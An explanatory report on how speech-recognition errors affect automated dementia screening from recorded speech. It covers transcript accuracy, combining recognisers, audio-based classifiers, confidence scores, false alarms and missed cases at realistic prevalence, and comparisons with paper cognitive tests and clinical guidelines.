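Many recognition errors leave pauses unchanged because the wrong word takes up about the same time as the right one, as when "school" replaces "stool". Deletions, where the recogniser drops a word, do change pauses. For example, a speaker might pause for 0.4 seconds, say "um" for 0.3 seconds and pause for another 0.4. If the recogniser drops the "um", the two short pauses become one medium pause of 1.1 seconds, which preserves some evidence of the hesitation. But dropping a quietly spoken "cookie" also creates a longer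 pause, so a healthy speaker with a soft voice could appear to hesitate.

### Combining several recognisers

Different recognisers often make different mistakes, so a program can compare their transcripts and choose the most likely word at each point. *The California Cognitive Assessment Battery (CCAB)* describes a set of computerised tests whose software does this by lining up the transcripts word by word and taking a weighted vote.

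If three recognisers each got 10% of words wrong and their errors were independent, a simple majority would be wrong for at most 2.8% of words:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Real errors are not independent, since a mumbled word can defeat all three.

Woods, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in automated speech transcription during cognitive testing*, compared seven recognisers on 453 people with an average age of 60.5. The participants retold two stories and described a picture, speaking more than 400,000 words in total. WER ranged from 3.7% for the best recogniser to 47.7% for the worst. Combining all seven gave a WER of 2.1%, or about 16 fewer errors per 1,000 words than the best recogniser alone.

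Woods and colleagues pooled the story and picture tasks, so it is unclear which gained more. In an earlier study of 442 healthy adults, *Consensus automatic speech recognition (CASR) in the California Cognitive Assessment Battery (CCAB)* (Woods, Hall and colleagues, 2022), the combined system was above 99% accurate on tests with a limited set of answers, such as repeating digits, and above 95% accurate on free speech.

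*Enhancing Automated Voice Cognitive Assessment with Multiple Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* measured the gain from combining recognisers on one task, remembering pairs of words. It compared automatic and human scoring of 3,333 answers from 150 people. The best single recogniser gave the right score 91% of the time, the best pair 94.5% and the best three 95%. Most of the benefit came from adding a second recogniser, so a clinic may not need to pay for seven.

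Some of the accuracy in the 2025 study came from favourable conditions. Participants wore noise-cancelling headset microphones, and the researchers gave each recogniser a list of words from the stories and the picture. Reviewers produced the reference transcripts by correcting drafts in the battery's software. If the combined system produced those drafts, any error the reviewers missed would have counted as correct.

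None of these studies tested a dementia classifier. Voting could even remove useful signs, because if five of seven recognisers leave out an "um", the vote may too. The method suits item-by-item tests better, since a correctly recognised animal or digit directly improves the score.

*Semi-Supervised Clustering for Identification of MCI and Dementia Cohorts* used a single recogniser, Amazon's, and gave it a list of expected words. Error rates of 5.8% for a word-list test and 8.7% for a digit test remained, but these figures don't show how much the list helped. The list could also bias the recogniser towards correct answers, giving a patient credit for a word they didn't quite say.

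### Giving the classifier the sound

A classifier that receives the recording can use information that the recogniser lost. Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?*, tested this with language models from the Qwen family. They passed each model's internal vectors to a small neural network, which made the classification. They used ADReSS and LEADS, a study of early-onset Alzheimer's disease with more than 300 participants, whose average age was 57. The AUCs were as follows:

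| Input | ADReSS, manual transcripts | LEADS, Whisper transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 0.628 | 0.663 |
| Text only | 0.847 | 0.873 |
| Sound and text | 0.889 | 0.944 |

Classifiers did much worse with sound alone than with text, but the gap depends on the model. One that used only the vectors from Whisper's encoder had an AUC of 0.877 on ADReSS.

Wang and colleagues also trained BERT on manual and Whisper transcripts from LEADS. In the hardest task, separating Alzheimer's disease, other cognitive impairment and no impairment, using Whisper transcripts lowered the AUC by 0.033, from 0.760 to 0.727. When the classifier also received the sound, the AUC fell by only 0.009, from 0.828 to 0.819. This smaller loss could be due to chance, because the results varied widely between the ten parts of the data (standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.15). In the simpler task of separating impaired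 from unimpaired people, BERT did slightly better with Whisper transcripts (0.962) than with manual ones (0.941), even without the sound.

Other studies found less value in sound. Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, tested language models on the 71 people in the ADReSSo test set, using transcripts from Amazon's recogniser. The best model that received both sound and text had an F1 of 0.80 for impaired people, while the best text-only models reached 0.83. Liu and colleagues found that manual transcripts gave better results than the original audio with every classification method they tried.

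### Skipping the transcript altogether

*Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* describes a system built on Kimi-Audio, a speech language model that takes the recording directly. The system correctly classified 89.3% of people in the ADReSSo test set, compared with 80.2% for a text-only language model using Whisper transcripts. The difference is six or seven people out of 71, and some of it may come from the change of language model rather than the change of input.

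The system did much worse on new recordings from 166 people at two Beijing hospitals, whom the researchers sorted into normal, MCI and dementia groups by their scores on short cognitive tests. Accuracy was 51% to 64%, depending on the speaking task, compared with 33% for guessing among three equally likely groups. It was highest when people talked about their family, hobbies and health. These groups are harder to separate than the patients and controls in ADReSSo, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean the method failed, but it is closer to what a clinic would see.

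Classifiers that use sound are also more exposed to recording artefacts, such as the examiner's voice in ADReSSo and the background noise described in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*. A better result from sound on ADReSSo therefore needs confirmation on other recordings. When tested on ADReSS, Wang and colleagues' sound-and-text classifier had an AUC of 0.782 if trained on LEADS, compared with 0.889 if trained on ADReSS. When tested on LEADS, it had an AUC of 0.775 if trained on ADReSS, compared with 0.944 if trained on LEADS. Differences in the tasks and patients could explain much of these drops, so they don't directly measure the effect of artefacts.

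Skipping the transcript also makes results harder to check. With a transcript, a clinician can see that the recogniser wrote "school" for "stool", or that half the description is missing. The Kimi-Audio system instead writes a short explanation of the signs in the recording. Clinicians reviewed 327 samples and rated how well the recordings supported the explanations, giving an average of 4.71, apparently out of 5.

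An explanation can be rated highly without giving the real reason for the label. The system produces the label and the explanation through two separate outputs, so it could describe real hesitations while basing the label on background noise. Google's Gemini model wrote the explanations used to train the system, and it already had the correct label when it wrote them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, written explanations were sometimes hallucinated or inconsistent. It would be safer to keep a transcript for staff to check, even if the classifier mainly uses the sound.

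### Better recordings and a check for missing speech

Speech recognisers can miss much of what a person says when the audio is poor. Diaz-Asper, Holmlund and colleagues (2022), in *Using automated syllable counting to detect missing information in speech transcripts*, ran Google's recogniser on telephone conversations with 91 older adults. Human transcripts averaged 337 words and the automatic ones 180, with a word error rate (WER) of 63%. For clearer recordings from a mobile app, WER was 17% for healthy speakers and 45% for people with serious mental illness. The speakers and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the equipment.

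A headset microphone, like those Woods and colleagues used, should pick up less background noise and less of the examiner's voice. Separating the voices after recording can be difficult. Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment*, tried automatic separation on picture descriptions and found it too unreliable to use. No study described here measured how much a better microphone improves a dementia classifier.

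A clinic can also look for missing speech without a manual transcript. Diaz-Asper and colleagues used a program that counts syllables from the loudness and voicing of the sound, then compared the count with the syllables in the transcript:

share missing = 1 − (syllables in transcript / syllables counted in audio)

In the telephone recordings, the automatic transcripts averaged 251 syllables and the program counted an average of 597 in the audio, so 58% appeared to be missing. The true share was about 45%, because the program had overcounted and human transcripts averaged only 453 syllables. The estimated share still correlated with WER at 0.91, so it identified the worst transcripts well. In the clear recordings of healthy speakers, the correlation was 0.01 because most errors were substitutions, which barely change the number of syllables. A clinic can therefore use the method to detect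 lost speech but not wrong words.

### Are confidence scores reliable?

Many recognisers give each word a confidence score, which could show staff where to look for errors. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine recognisers on 90 English recordings of unimpaired speech. Low scores identified only 36% to 64% of the wrong words, and about half of the words they flagged had been transcribed correctly. The researchers chose the best threshold for each recording using the correct transcript, so results in ordinary use would be worse. Deleted words had no score, so the scores can't show staff where words are missing, which is a serious problem in dementia screening.

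Highlighting doubtful words didn't help people correct errors either. Thirty-six participants edited German transcripts as the audio played, without being able to replay it. They removed 47% of the errors without highlighting and 45% to 48% with it.

Confidence scores were more useful for ranking whole transcripts. For all nine recognisers, transcripts with a higher average score had fewer errors, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.88. Woods and colleagues found that a confidence score based on agreement among seven recognisers correlated with accuracy at 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the best single recogniser.

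Neither study tested people with dementia. Kuhn and colleagues cite research suggesting that confidence scores become less reliable as recognition errors increase, so the scores may work worst on the patient transcripts that most need checking. In Soroski and colleagues' reading task, Google's average confidence was almost as high for patients as for controls, although the patients' transcripts had more errors.

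### Withholding uncertain results

A classifier can have a confidence score of its own. Wu, Zhang and Woodland (2024), in *Confidence Estimation for Automatic Detection of Depression and Alzheimer's Disease*, built one for ADReSS using Whisper transcripts with a WER of 32.8%. Their network produces a positive number for each label, α₁ and α₂, and the confidence in the first label is:

confidence = α₁ / (α₁ + α₂)

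The system's accuracy rose from 0.800 to 0.920 when it gave a result only at 80% confidence or more. For example, values of 9 and 1 give a confidence of 90%, so the system would give a result, while values of 6 and 4 give 60%, so it would not.

The people without a result still need an assessment, and Wu and colleagues don't report how many there were. If half the people got a result, accuracy for the other half would have been 68%, since overall accuracy was 80%. The confidence scores also differed from the actual accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average.

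Lima and colleagues used a similar rule with three colours, setting aside uncertain cases as amber. This raised specificity by 13% on the ADReSSo test set. They note that uncertainty is expected in people with MCI, so the amber group would probably contain many of the people early screening is meant to find.

A classifier can assign a label with high confidence even when the transcript is poor. If a distant microphone misses half of a healthy person's description, the remaining text may look so much like a patient's that the classifier flags it with high confidence. A clinic would therefore need a separate check on the recording or transcript.

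### Who gets excluded, and who corrects the transcript?

Rejecting poor recordings would probably exclude impaired people more often. Botha, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Self-Administered Speech Assessment in Clinical Neurology*, studied 1,000 consecutive patients who began an eight-task speech test on their own devices. Of these, 891 produced usable audio on every task. The odds of producing a full set were 0.41 times as high for people with cognitive or language impairment as for the others, after adjustment for age and sex (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.64). If this ratio applied to the whole group, roughly 20% of impaired people would lack a full set of usable recordings, compared with 9% of the others.

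A clinic can't rely on patients to report unusable recordings, because 49 of the 74 people who had at least one had reported nothing wrong. Since 98% of tasks produced usable audio, a clinic that repeated a failed task would exclude far fewer people than one that rejected the whole test when one task failed.

Some people drop out before any quality check. In the story-recall study by Skirrow and colleagues, older and more impaired participants were less likely to do the optional tests at home, and those who did took part less often. The researchers suggest that supervised sessions, in a clinic or by video call, may suit more impaired people better.

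Having a person review doubtful transcripts avoids excluding anyone, but it takes time. The review tool that Woods and colleagues describe can show every word or only those below a chosen confidence level. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), partly automated transcription and feature coding of a picture description took 16.6 minutes per speaker with aphasia. At that rate, reviewing a fifth of 10,000 recordings would take about 550 hours, a quarter of the time needed to transcribe all of them by hand.

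Human correction can introduce errors if the classifier was trained on uncorrected speech recognition transcripts. When a reviewer restores missing fillers and repetitions, even a healthy speaker's transcript looks more impaired than the transcripts used in training. Before adopting human review, a clinic should correct a random sample of transcripts from patients and healthy volunteers by hand, then check how often the classifier's label changes in each group.

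## How many people would be wrongly flagged or missed?

If one person in ten has dementia, replacing manual transcripts with ASR transcripts could add roughly 60 to 110 false alarms per 1,000 people screened. These figures come from two studies, published in 2019 and 2024, that report sensitivity and specificity for both kinds of transcript. Missed cases rose slightly in the first study and fell in the second. The higher figure for false alarms is based on only three people, so it is much less certain.

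### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Kang and colleagues got 42 of 48 labels right with either kind of transcript, but the classifier made different mistakes:

| Transcripts | Patients flagged | Patients missed | Controls cleared | Controls flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 20 | 4 | 22 | 2 | 83% | 92% |
| ASR | 23 | 1 | 19 | 5 | 96% | 79% |

Half of the people in this test had Alzheimer's disease, far more than in a screening programme. To apply the same error rates to 1,000 people being screened, suppose that the prevalence (the share who have dementia) is 10%, so 100 people have it and 900 do not.

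- With manual transcripts, the classifier flags 100 × 20/24 = 83 people with dementia and misses 17. It also wrongly flags 900 × 2/24 = 75 people.
- With ASR transcripts, it flags 100 × 23/24 = 96 people with dementia and misses 4. It wrongly flags 900 × 5/24 = 188 people.

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have dementia, falls from 83/(83 + 75) = 53% to 96/(96 + 188) = 34%. At 34%, about two out of three flagged people would not have dementia.

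The gains and losses from using ASR cancelled out in the test, but they don't here because people without dementia outnumber those with it by nine to one. Of these 1,000 people, the classifier would label 908 correctly with manual transcripts and 808 with ASR.

### How certain is the increase in false alarms?

Only three controls changed label, all from "healthy" to "Alzheimer's disease". If either direction were equally likely, all three would change in the same direction one time in four (exact McNemar test, p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25). With 24 controls, the 95% confidence interval for the 79% specificity is about 60% to 91%, which corresponds to 80 to 360 false alarms.

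When patients are included, seven of the eight changed labels moved towards "Alzheimer's disease", which makes the evidence for a shift somewhat stronger but still just short of statistical significance. (According to the paper's text, the eighth person went from missed to detected, but the table implies the reverse.) A shift in this direction also makes sense because Kang and colleagues noticed that healthy participants generally mentioned about twice as many of the picture's keywords as patients did, so they have more keywords to lose when the recogniser misses some.

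Kang and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.88 for both kinds of transcript, but this figure may contain no information about whether ASR changed the ranking of patients and controls. An AUC calculated from yes/no labels instead of scores equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.875 for both rows of the table and rounds to 0.88.

### A larger sample with an older recogniser

Balagopalan and colleagues ran their classifier on real output from Kaldi's ASpIRE model as well as on the artificial errors described earlier. Their results depend less on a handful of people because they used 409 recordings. Sensitivity fell from 79.3% with manual transcripts to 76.0% with automatic ones, and specificity from 80.8% to 74.4%.

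At 10% prevalence, false alarms rise from 173 to 231 per 1,000 people and missed cases from 21 to 24. The positive predictive value falls from 31% to 25%. Unlike in Kang and colleagues' test, the extra false alarms do not come with better detection.

The drop in specificity means that about 15 more of the 229 recordings of healthy people were wrongly flagged. If one label in six changed, as in Kang and colleagues' test, a net change that large would be unlikely to come from chance. However, the recordings come from only 93 people, and repeated recordings of one person are not independent evidence.

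The estimated loss of accuracy is out of date because it comes from ASpIRE, whose error rate on the ADReSS dataset was about twice that of Whisper-large. A current recogniser should reduce screening accuracy by less. But in some newer studies that report small losses of accuracy, the false alarm rate could still have changed by more.

### A realistic group of people to screen

A prevalence of 10% is close to the rate among all older people. About one in nine Americans aged 65 and over has Alzheimer's dementia, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *facts and figures* (2026). That figure includes people who already have a diagnosis and don't need screening. In England, about two-thirds of people over 65 thought to have dementia had a recorded diagnosis, according to NHS England's *Primary Care Dementia Data, June 2026* (2026).

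*Undiagnosed dementia and mortality among older adults* (Aliberti, Avelino‐Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a better figure, based on a 2016 survey of 9,539 Americans aged 65 and over living in the community. People counted as having dementia if they scored poorly on cognitive tests and had difficulty with everyday tasks. For those who couldn't be tested, the study relied on an informant's report. Of the 8,904 people without an existing diagnosis, 494 (5.5%) had dementia, or about 5% after weighting the sample to match the US population.

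This table compares the results per 1,000 people at both prevalences:

| Study and transcripts | False alarms, 10% | Missed, 10% | Predictive value, 10% | False alarms, 5% | Missed, 5% | Predictive value, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, manual | 75 | 17 | 53% | 79 | 8 | 34% |
| Kang and colleagues, ASR | 188 | 4 | 34% | 198 | 2 | 19% |
| Balagopalan and colleagues, manual | 173 | 21 | 31% | 182 | 10 | 18% |
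| Balagopalan and colleagues, ASR | 231 | 24 | 25% | 244 | 12 | 13% |

Halving the prevalence lowers the positive predictive value more than switching from manual to ASR transcripts in Balagopalan and colleagues' study. *MMSE in primary care practice* (2025) similarly warns that the Mini-Mental State Examination's positive predictive value tends to be lower in primary care because fewer of the people tested are impaired.

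Predictive values this low occur in real programmes. *Variation in dementia screening outcomes* (Qiu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme in Guangdong, China, that used questionnaires and short cognitive tests, not speech analysis. Primary care staff screened 2,823 people aged 65 and over and flagged 654. Psychiatrists examined 595 of these and found dementia in 63, a predictive value of 11%. They didn't examine people who had screened negative, so we can't tell from these results how many cases the programme missed.

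Some clinics serve people at higher risk. Kulshreshtha, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Unrecognized Cognitive Impairment in Federally Qualified Health Centers*, assessed 204 patients without a diagnosis at US health centres that mainly serve people on low incomes. They found dementia in 12.3% and MCI in 62.3%. The rates across such clinics may be lower, since only about a quarter of the 844 people approached completed the study.

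The table counts everyone without dementia as healthy, including the many people with MCI. But a classifier trained on healthy people and patients with Alzheimer's disease would probably flag people with MCI more often than healthy people. Those flags would be false alarms for dementia, although some of those people would still benefit from an assessment.

### Moving the threshold

A clinic can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more cases. Whether this can undo the effect of recognition errors depends on how the errors change the scores.

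Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging −1 for healthy people and +1 for patients. If scores above 0 are flagged, sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. If recognition errors raise everyone's score by 0.5, sensitivity rises to 93% and specificity falls to 69%. At 10% prevalence, false alarms almost double, from 143 to 278 per 1,000 people screened, while missed cases fall from 16 to 7. People still rank in the same order, so raising the threshold to 0.5 restores the original results.

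Recognition errors can also push individual scores up or down unpredictably. If this increases the standard deviation of scores from 1 to 1.25, sensitivity and specificity both fall to 79%. No threshold can restore both, because the scores of patients and healthy people overlap more.

One way to tell these effects apart is to estimate the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations:

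separation = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(84%) is about 1. The formula assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. For Kang and colleagues, the separation is 2.35 with manual transcripts and 2.54 with ASR, which is practically the same given the small sample. Their results therefore look like a shift in everyone's scores, which a new threshold could correct. For Balagopalan and colleagues, the separation falls from 1.69 to 1.36 with ASR, so the two groups' scores overlapped more.

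In that situation, a clinic can only choose which type of error increases. By the same formula, keeping false alarms at the manual level of 173 would lower sensitivity to 69% and raise missed cases from 21 to 31. Keeping missed cases at 21 would raise false alarms to about 264.

Kang and colleagues set their threshold on manual transcripts. Words lost in speech recognition tend to move a description towards the Alzheimer's side, so a shift was likely in their experiment. A clinic would need to set its threshold on transcripts made by the recogniser it plans to use, from people whose diagnosis is known.

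Even a small shift in scores could affect many people, because many patients get borderline results when screened. In a US primary care study of a digital cognitive test, reported in Medical Economics (2025), 36.5% of 1,722 patients scored as borderline and 13.7% as definitely impaired.

The usual threshold of 0.5 also depends on prevalence. A classifier trained on equal numbers of patients and controls, as in ADReSS, gives probabilities that apply to a group in which half the people are ill. To convert them for another group:

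real odds of dementia = score / (1 − score) × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

At 10% prevalence, a person who scores exactly at the 0.5 threshold has a 10% chance of having dementia, or odds of 1 to 9. Flagging that person is worthwhile only if missing a case is at least nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. At 5% prevalence, missing a case would have to be at least 19 times as bad.

### What happens after a false alarm

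A false alarm leads to more tests and perhaps months of worry. The 2016 review *Early Dementia Screening* lists anxiety and depression among the possible effects on people who don't have dementia. It also warns that people can lose their job, driving licence and social standing after a diagnosis. A flag from a classifier shouldn't have those consequences by itself, but research reviewed in *Attitudes and Preferences Towards Screening for Dementia* (2024) found concern that people would mistake a risk score for a diagnosis. In *Dilemmas of early dementia screening among community-dwelling older adults* (2026), some participants avoided screening because they feared that neighbours would gossip about a low score or laugh at them.

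Trials have found less distress from dementia screening than feared. *Risks and benefits of screening for dementia in primary care* (Fowler, Perkins and colleagues, 2020) found no harm from screening on measures of depression and anxiety. The trial randomly assigned about 4,000 people aged 65 and over to screening or no screening and followed them for a year, according to NEJM Journal Watch. A later trial found no worsening in relatives' quality of life, depression or anxiety over two years, according to HealthDay's *dementia screening safe for families trial finds* (2026).

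These averages could still hide distress among the people who screened positive, because they made up only 8% of those screened in the first trial. If a positive result raised their anxiety by half a standard deviation, the average for everyone screened would rise by only 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 standard deviations, which is very hard to detect. With ASR transcripts, Balagopalan and colleagues' classifier would flag about 28% of people at 5% prevalence, more than three times the share in the trial.

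False alarms also affect people who do have dementia, because everyone flagged joins the same queue. Waits for specialist neurology clinics can exceed three years, according to *Early cognitive screening for individuals on the dementia continuum* (2026). Kang and colleagues' figures imply that, at 10% prevalence, screening 1,000 people would produce 158 referrals with manual transcripts and 283 with ASR. A clinic that assessed ten new people a week would need about 16 weeks to see everyone referred using manual transcripts and about 28 weeks with ASR.

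### What a missed case loses

People whose dementia is missed at screening may be too ill by the time of diagnosis for drugs that work only early in the disease. Lecanemab and donanemab modestly slow decline in people with MCI or early dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, according to *Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations* (2026). An early diagnosis also gives patients and families more time to plan.

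Missed dementia can also make other medical care less safe. Kulshreshtha and colleagues cite research linking delayed diagnosis to falls, abuse and polypharmacy (taking many medicines at once). They note that people with unrecognised impairment are less likely to follow treatment for their other conditions.

Aliberti and colleagues found that Americans with undiagnosed dementia died at 1.9 times the rate of people without dementia over four years, after adjustment for age, frailty and other illnesses. The researchers caution that finding cases might not reduce deaths by itself. People with diagnosed dementia died at an even higher rate, probably because doctors tend to diagnose the disease late.

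The benefit of detecting a case depends on what follows. Many people who screened positive in Fowler and colleagues' trial refused further assessment. Fowler, who also led the trial of relatives, told Indiana University School of Medicine (2026) that early diagnosis may help caregivers when it leads to assessment, treatment and continuing support. Kang and colleagues' figures imply 12 or 13 extra cases per 1,000, but the number of people helped would therefore be smaller.

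Compared with no screening, a missed case is mostly a lost chance to detect dementia, since the person had no diagnosis beforehand. But a negative result could discourage someone with early symptoms from seeing a doctor. In Aliberti and colleagues' US sample, about 39% of people with undiagnosed dementia reported no memory problems, so a screening test may be the only thing that would prompt an assessment for them.

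## What would a clinic need to see before accepting the loss?

A clinic would need to know how many people the complete system misses and how many it wrongly flags among patients like its own. It could then compare those numbers with results from manual transcripts, results from the short tests it already uses, or a fixed minimum. Few speech studies report such numbers, and results from benchmark recordings are a poor substitute. *Design of an artificial intelligence model to screen spontaneous speech* (Madden, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that flagged 93% of patients' recordings in its original dataset but only 44% in a separate one.

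### No worse than a human transcript

The narrowest standard looks only at what the recogniser costs. The clinic chooses a margin, such as five percentage points of sensitivity, and accepts ASR if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below it:

upper limit of (manual result − ASR result) < margin

Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. It is stricter than finding "no significant difference", a result that a small study can produce even when the loss is large.

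*Leveraging speech and artificial intelligence to screen for early Alzheimer's disease* (Fristed, Skirrow and colleagues, 2022) came closer to this standard than most studies. The researchers asked 200 people in Britain and the United States, about half of whom had MCI or mild Alzheimer's disease, to retell three stories immediately and again after a delay. A language model compared the retellings with the originals and with each other. Using ASR transcripts with a WER of 16%, the system detected impairment with an AUC of 0.83. It detected amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, with an AUC of 0.77.

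AUC did not differ significantly between manual and ASR transcripts in any of four comparisons. For amyloid in unimpaired people, ASR had the higher AUC (0.71 against 0.65, z = 1.91). The standard error is therefore about 0.03 (0.06/1.91), and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly no difference to a gain of 0.12, which would satisfy almost any margin for acceptable loss.

The result for detecting impairment is less clear. Its z-value was 0.39, and the sample was about twice as large, so the standard error was probably near 0.022. If manual transcripts did better, the loss could be as high as (0.39 + 1.96) × 0.022 ≈ 0.05. A clinic could accept that with a margin of 0.06 but not with one of 0.03.

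The small loss may depend on the task. Participants spoke for more than six minutes on average, compared with 71 seconds for a typical Cookie Theft description, so each wrong word mattered less.

A study needs many people with dementia to show that sensitivity has barely fallen, because sensitivity is measured only in them. If one in six of them gets a different label with ASR but the true loss is zero, the study needs about 520 people with dementia to rule out a loss of more than five percentage points. At a prevalence of 5%, researchers would have to test more than 10,000 people to find that many.

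A poor classifier can meet this standard because it has little accuracy to lose. In Soroski and colleagues' reading task, ASR made almost no difference, but the AUC was below 0.68 with either kind of transcript.

### No worse than a short paper test

A clinic could instead ask whether the speech test does as well as what it would replace. The Alzheimer's Association's *Evidence-based Clinical Practice Guideline on the Use of Cognitive Tests*, a draft from summer 2025, gives a useful yardstick. Its panel reviewed 15 studies of short, free tests in primary care and the community. It was willing to accept at most five missed cases and ten false alarms per 100 people tested, assuming that 34.2% of them have MCI or dementia. This translates into:

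minimum sensitivity = 1 − 5/34.2 = 85%

minimum specificity = 1 − 10/65.8 = 85%

No test in the review clearly met both limits. The AD8, eight questions answered by someone who knows the patient well, produced few enough false alarms but missed too many people. The Saint Louis University Mental Status exam (SLUMS) missed almost nobody but wrongly flagged 26 people per 100. The panel still suggested using either one, partly because it considered missed cases worse than false alarms. It advised against two widely used tests, the Mini-Cog and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment.

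This table applies the same prevalence to speech tests that used ASR transcripts. The sensitivity and specificity of Fristed and colleagues' test are calculated from the predictive values in their screening simulation.

| Test | Condition to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed per 100 | False alarms per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's limits | Any impairment | 85% | 85% | 5 | 10 |
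| AD8 | Any impairment | 77% | 87% | 8 | 9 |
| SLUMS | Any impairment | 98% | 61% | Under 1 | 26 |
| Mini-Cog | Any impairment | 39–50% | 73–78% | 17–21 | 15–18 |
| Fristed and colleagues | MCI or mild Alzheimer's | 68% | 85% | 11 | 10 |
| Balagopalan and colleagues | Alzheimer's | 76% | 74% | 8 | 17 |
| Kang and colleagues | Alzheimer's | 96% | 79% | 1 | 14 |

The classifiers in the last two rows look competitive, but they were tested on an easier task. They only had to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, while the paper tests also had to detect MCI. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is much less accurate for MCI than for dementia. Its sensitivity and specificity for dementia are 89% and 90%, according to the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020), which pooled 14 studies. For MCI, both are about 63%, according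 to a meta-analysis cited by Fristed and colleagues.

The story-recall test therefore gives the fairest comparison. It produced about as many false alarms as the AD8 and missed three more people per 100. This result may overstate the test's accuracy, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the same participants. Six impaired people also had no usable recordings, and counting them as missed would lower sensitivity from 68% to 64%.

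Fristed and colleagues estimated what would happen if primary care used their speech test instead of the MMSE. They assumed that 154 of every 1,000 people aged 65 and over had MCI. By their figures, the MMSE would find 97 of them and wrongly flag about 310 other people, while the speech test would find 105 and wrongly flag about 127. Most of the benefit would come from fewer false alarms.

However, the MMSE figures came from studies with different participants. The researchers couldn't have compared the two tests fairly on their own participants, because they had used MMSE scores to decide who could take part. Among those participants, a combination of five standard cognitive tests detected impairment slightly better than the speech test. Most of the researchers worked for Novoic, the company that developed the speech test, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Ideally, the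 same primary care patients would take both the speech test and a paper test, and specialists who didn't know either result would then examine them all.

### Above a fixed minimum

Fixed limits are simpler to apply, but they have to suit the purpose of the test. Fristed and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.75 as the minimum for clinical usefulness. All the ASR results from Heitz and colleagues exceed it (0.80 to 0.87). Soroski and colleagues' picture-description classifiers fall below it even with manual transcripts, the best scoring 0.743. However, AUC does not measure how many patients a system misses at the threshold in use.

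The *Alzheimer's Association Clinical Practice Guideline on the use of blood-based biomarkers* (2025) sets more specific limits for Alzheimer's blood tests. Specialists can use a test to decide who needs further investigation if it has a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 75%. To replace a brain scan or spinal fluid test, it needs at least 90% on both. Many commercial blood tests don't meet these limits, according to the guideline.

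Primary care has less access to confirmatory tests, so false alarms are harder to resolve. The Global CEO Initiative on Alzheimer's Disease, a private-sector coalition, recommends that first-stage blood tests in primary care have a sensitivity above 90% and a specificity above 85%, according to the review *Cutting through the noise*.

Kang and colleagues' classifier, with 96% sensitivity and 79% specificity, appears to meet the specialist limit for a first-stage blood test. But the sensitivity comes from 23 of 24 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 99%. Blood tests also serve a different purpose, which is to detect the biology of Alzheimer's disease in people already known to be impaired.

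The story-recall system attempted that job too. In people with MCI or mild Alzheimer's disease, it detected amyloid with an AUC of 0.82. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the specificity at a sensitivity of 90% is:

z(specificity) = √2 × z(0.82) − z(0.90) = 1.29 − 1.28 ≈ 0

A z-value of 0 corresponds to a specificity of about 50%, well below 75%. The system could still be useful for choosing people for drug trials. Fristed and colleagues estimate that screening people with MCI by speech first would reduce the number of brain scans by 35%, although a trial would have to recruit 54% more people. Missing a case is less serious in a trial, which loses a participant, than in a clinic, where a patient can go undiagnosed.

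Neither set of blood-test limits applies to speech tests. The Alzheimer's Association's draft guideline on cognitive tests excludes digital tests, so it sets no minimum for them either.

### Who should take the test?

The case for accepting errors is weaker if nobody has shown that screening helps. In 2020, the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening older adults who have no signs of impairment. No trial had clearly shown any of the possible benefits. The Task Force is updating this advice and published its *Final Research Plan* (2025) in June of that year.

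The Task Force doesn't count testing someone because of a concern as screening. The Alzheimer's Association's *Implementing Brief Cognitive Assessments in Adults Aged 55 and Older*, a 2026 guide for primary care, recommends an annual conversation about brain health from age 55. It suggests considering a short test for people with memory or functional concerns, some people with a history of vascular disease or a family history of dementia, and everyone aged 65 and over at their annual Medicare visit. According to the guide, evidence on how accurate such tests are in primary care is limited.

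A speech test would be easier to justify for people with cognitive concerns than for everyone over 65. Impairment is probably more common among people with such concerns, so a positive result would more often be correct, and a doctor is already involved. The guide tells doctors to explain that a positive result on a short test is not a diagnosis.

### Why benchmark results look better than clinical ones

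Benchmarks mostly compare people at opposite ends of the cognitive range. Madden and colleagues report that patients in the Pitt corpus score an average of 11 points lower than controls on the 30-point MMSE. In the story-recall study, the impaired group averaged 26.8 and the unimpaired group 28.8. Screening has to find people like that impaired group, whose scores overlap with those of healthy people.

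The mix of mild and advanced cases directly affects sensitivity:

overall sensitivity = share mild × sensitivity for mild cases + share advanced × sensitivity for advanced cases

Suppose a classifier detects 50% of mild cases and 90% of advanced ones. Its sensitivity is 80% on a benchmark where a quarter of the patients are mild cases. In a clinic where three-quarters are mild cases, the same recogniser and classifier would have a sensitivity of 60%.

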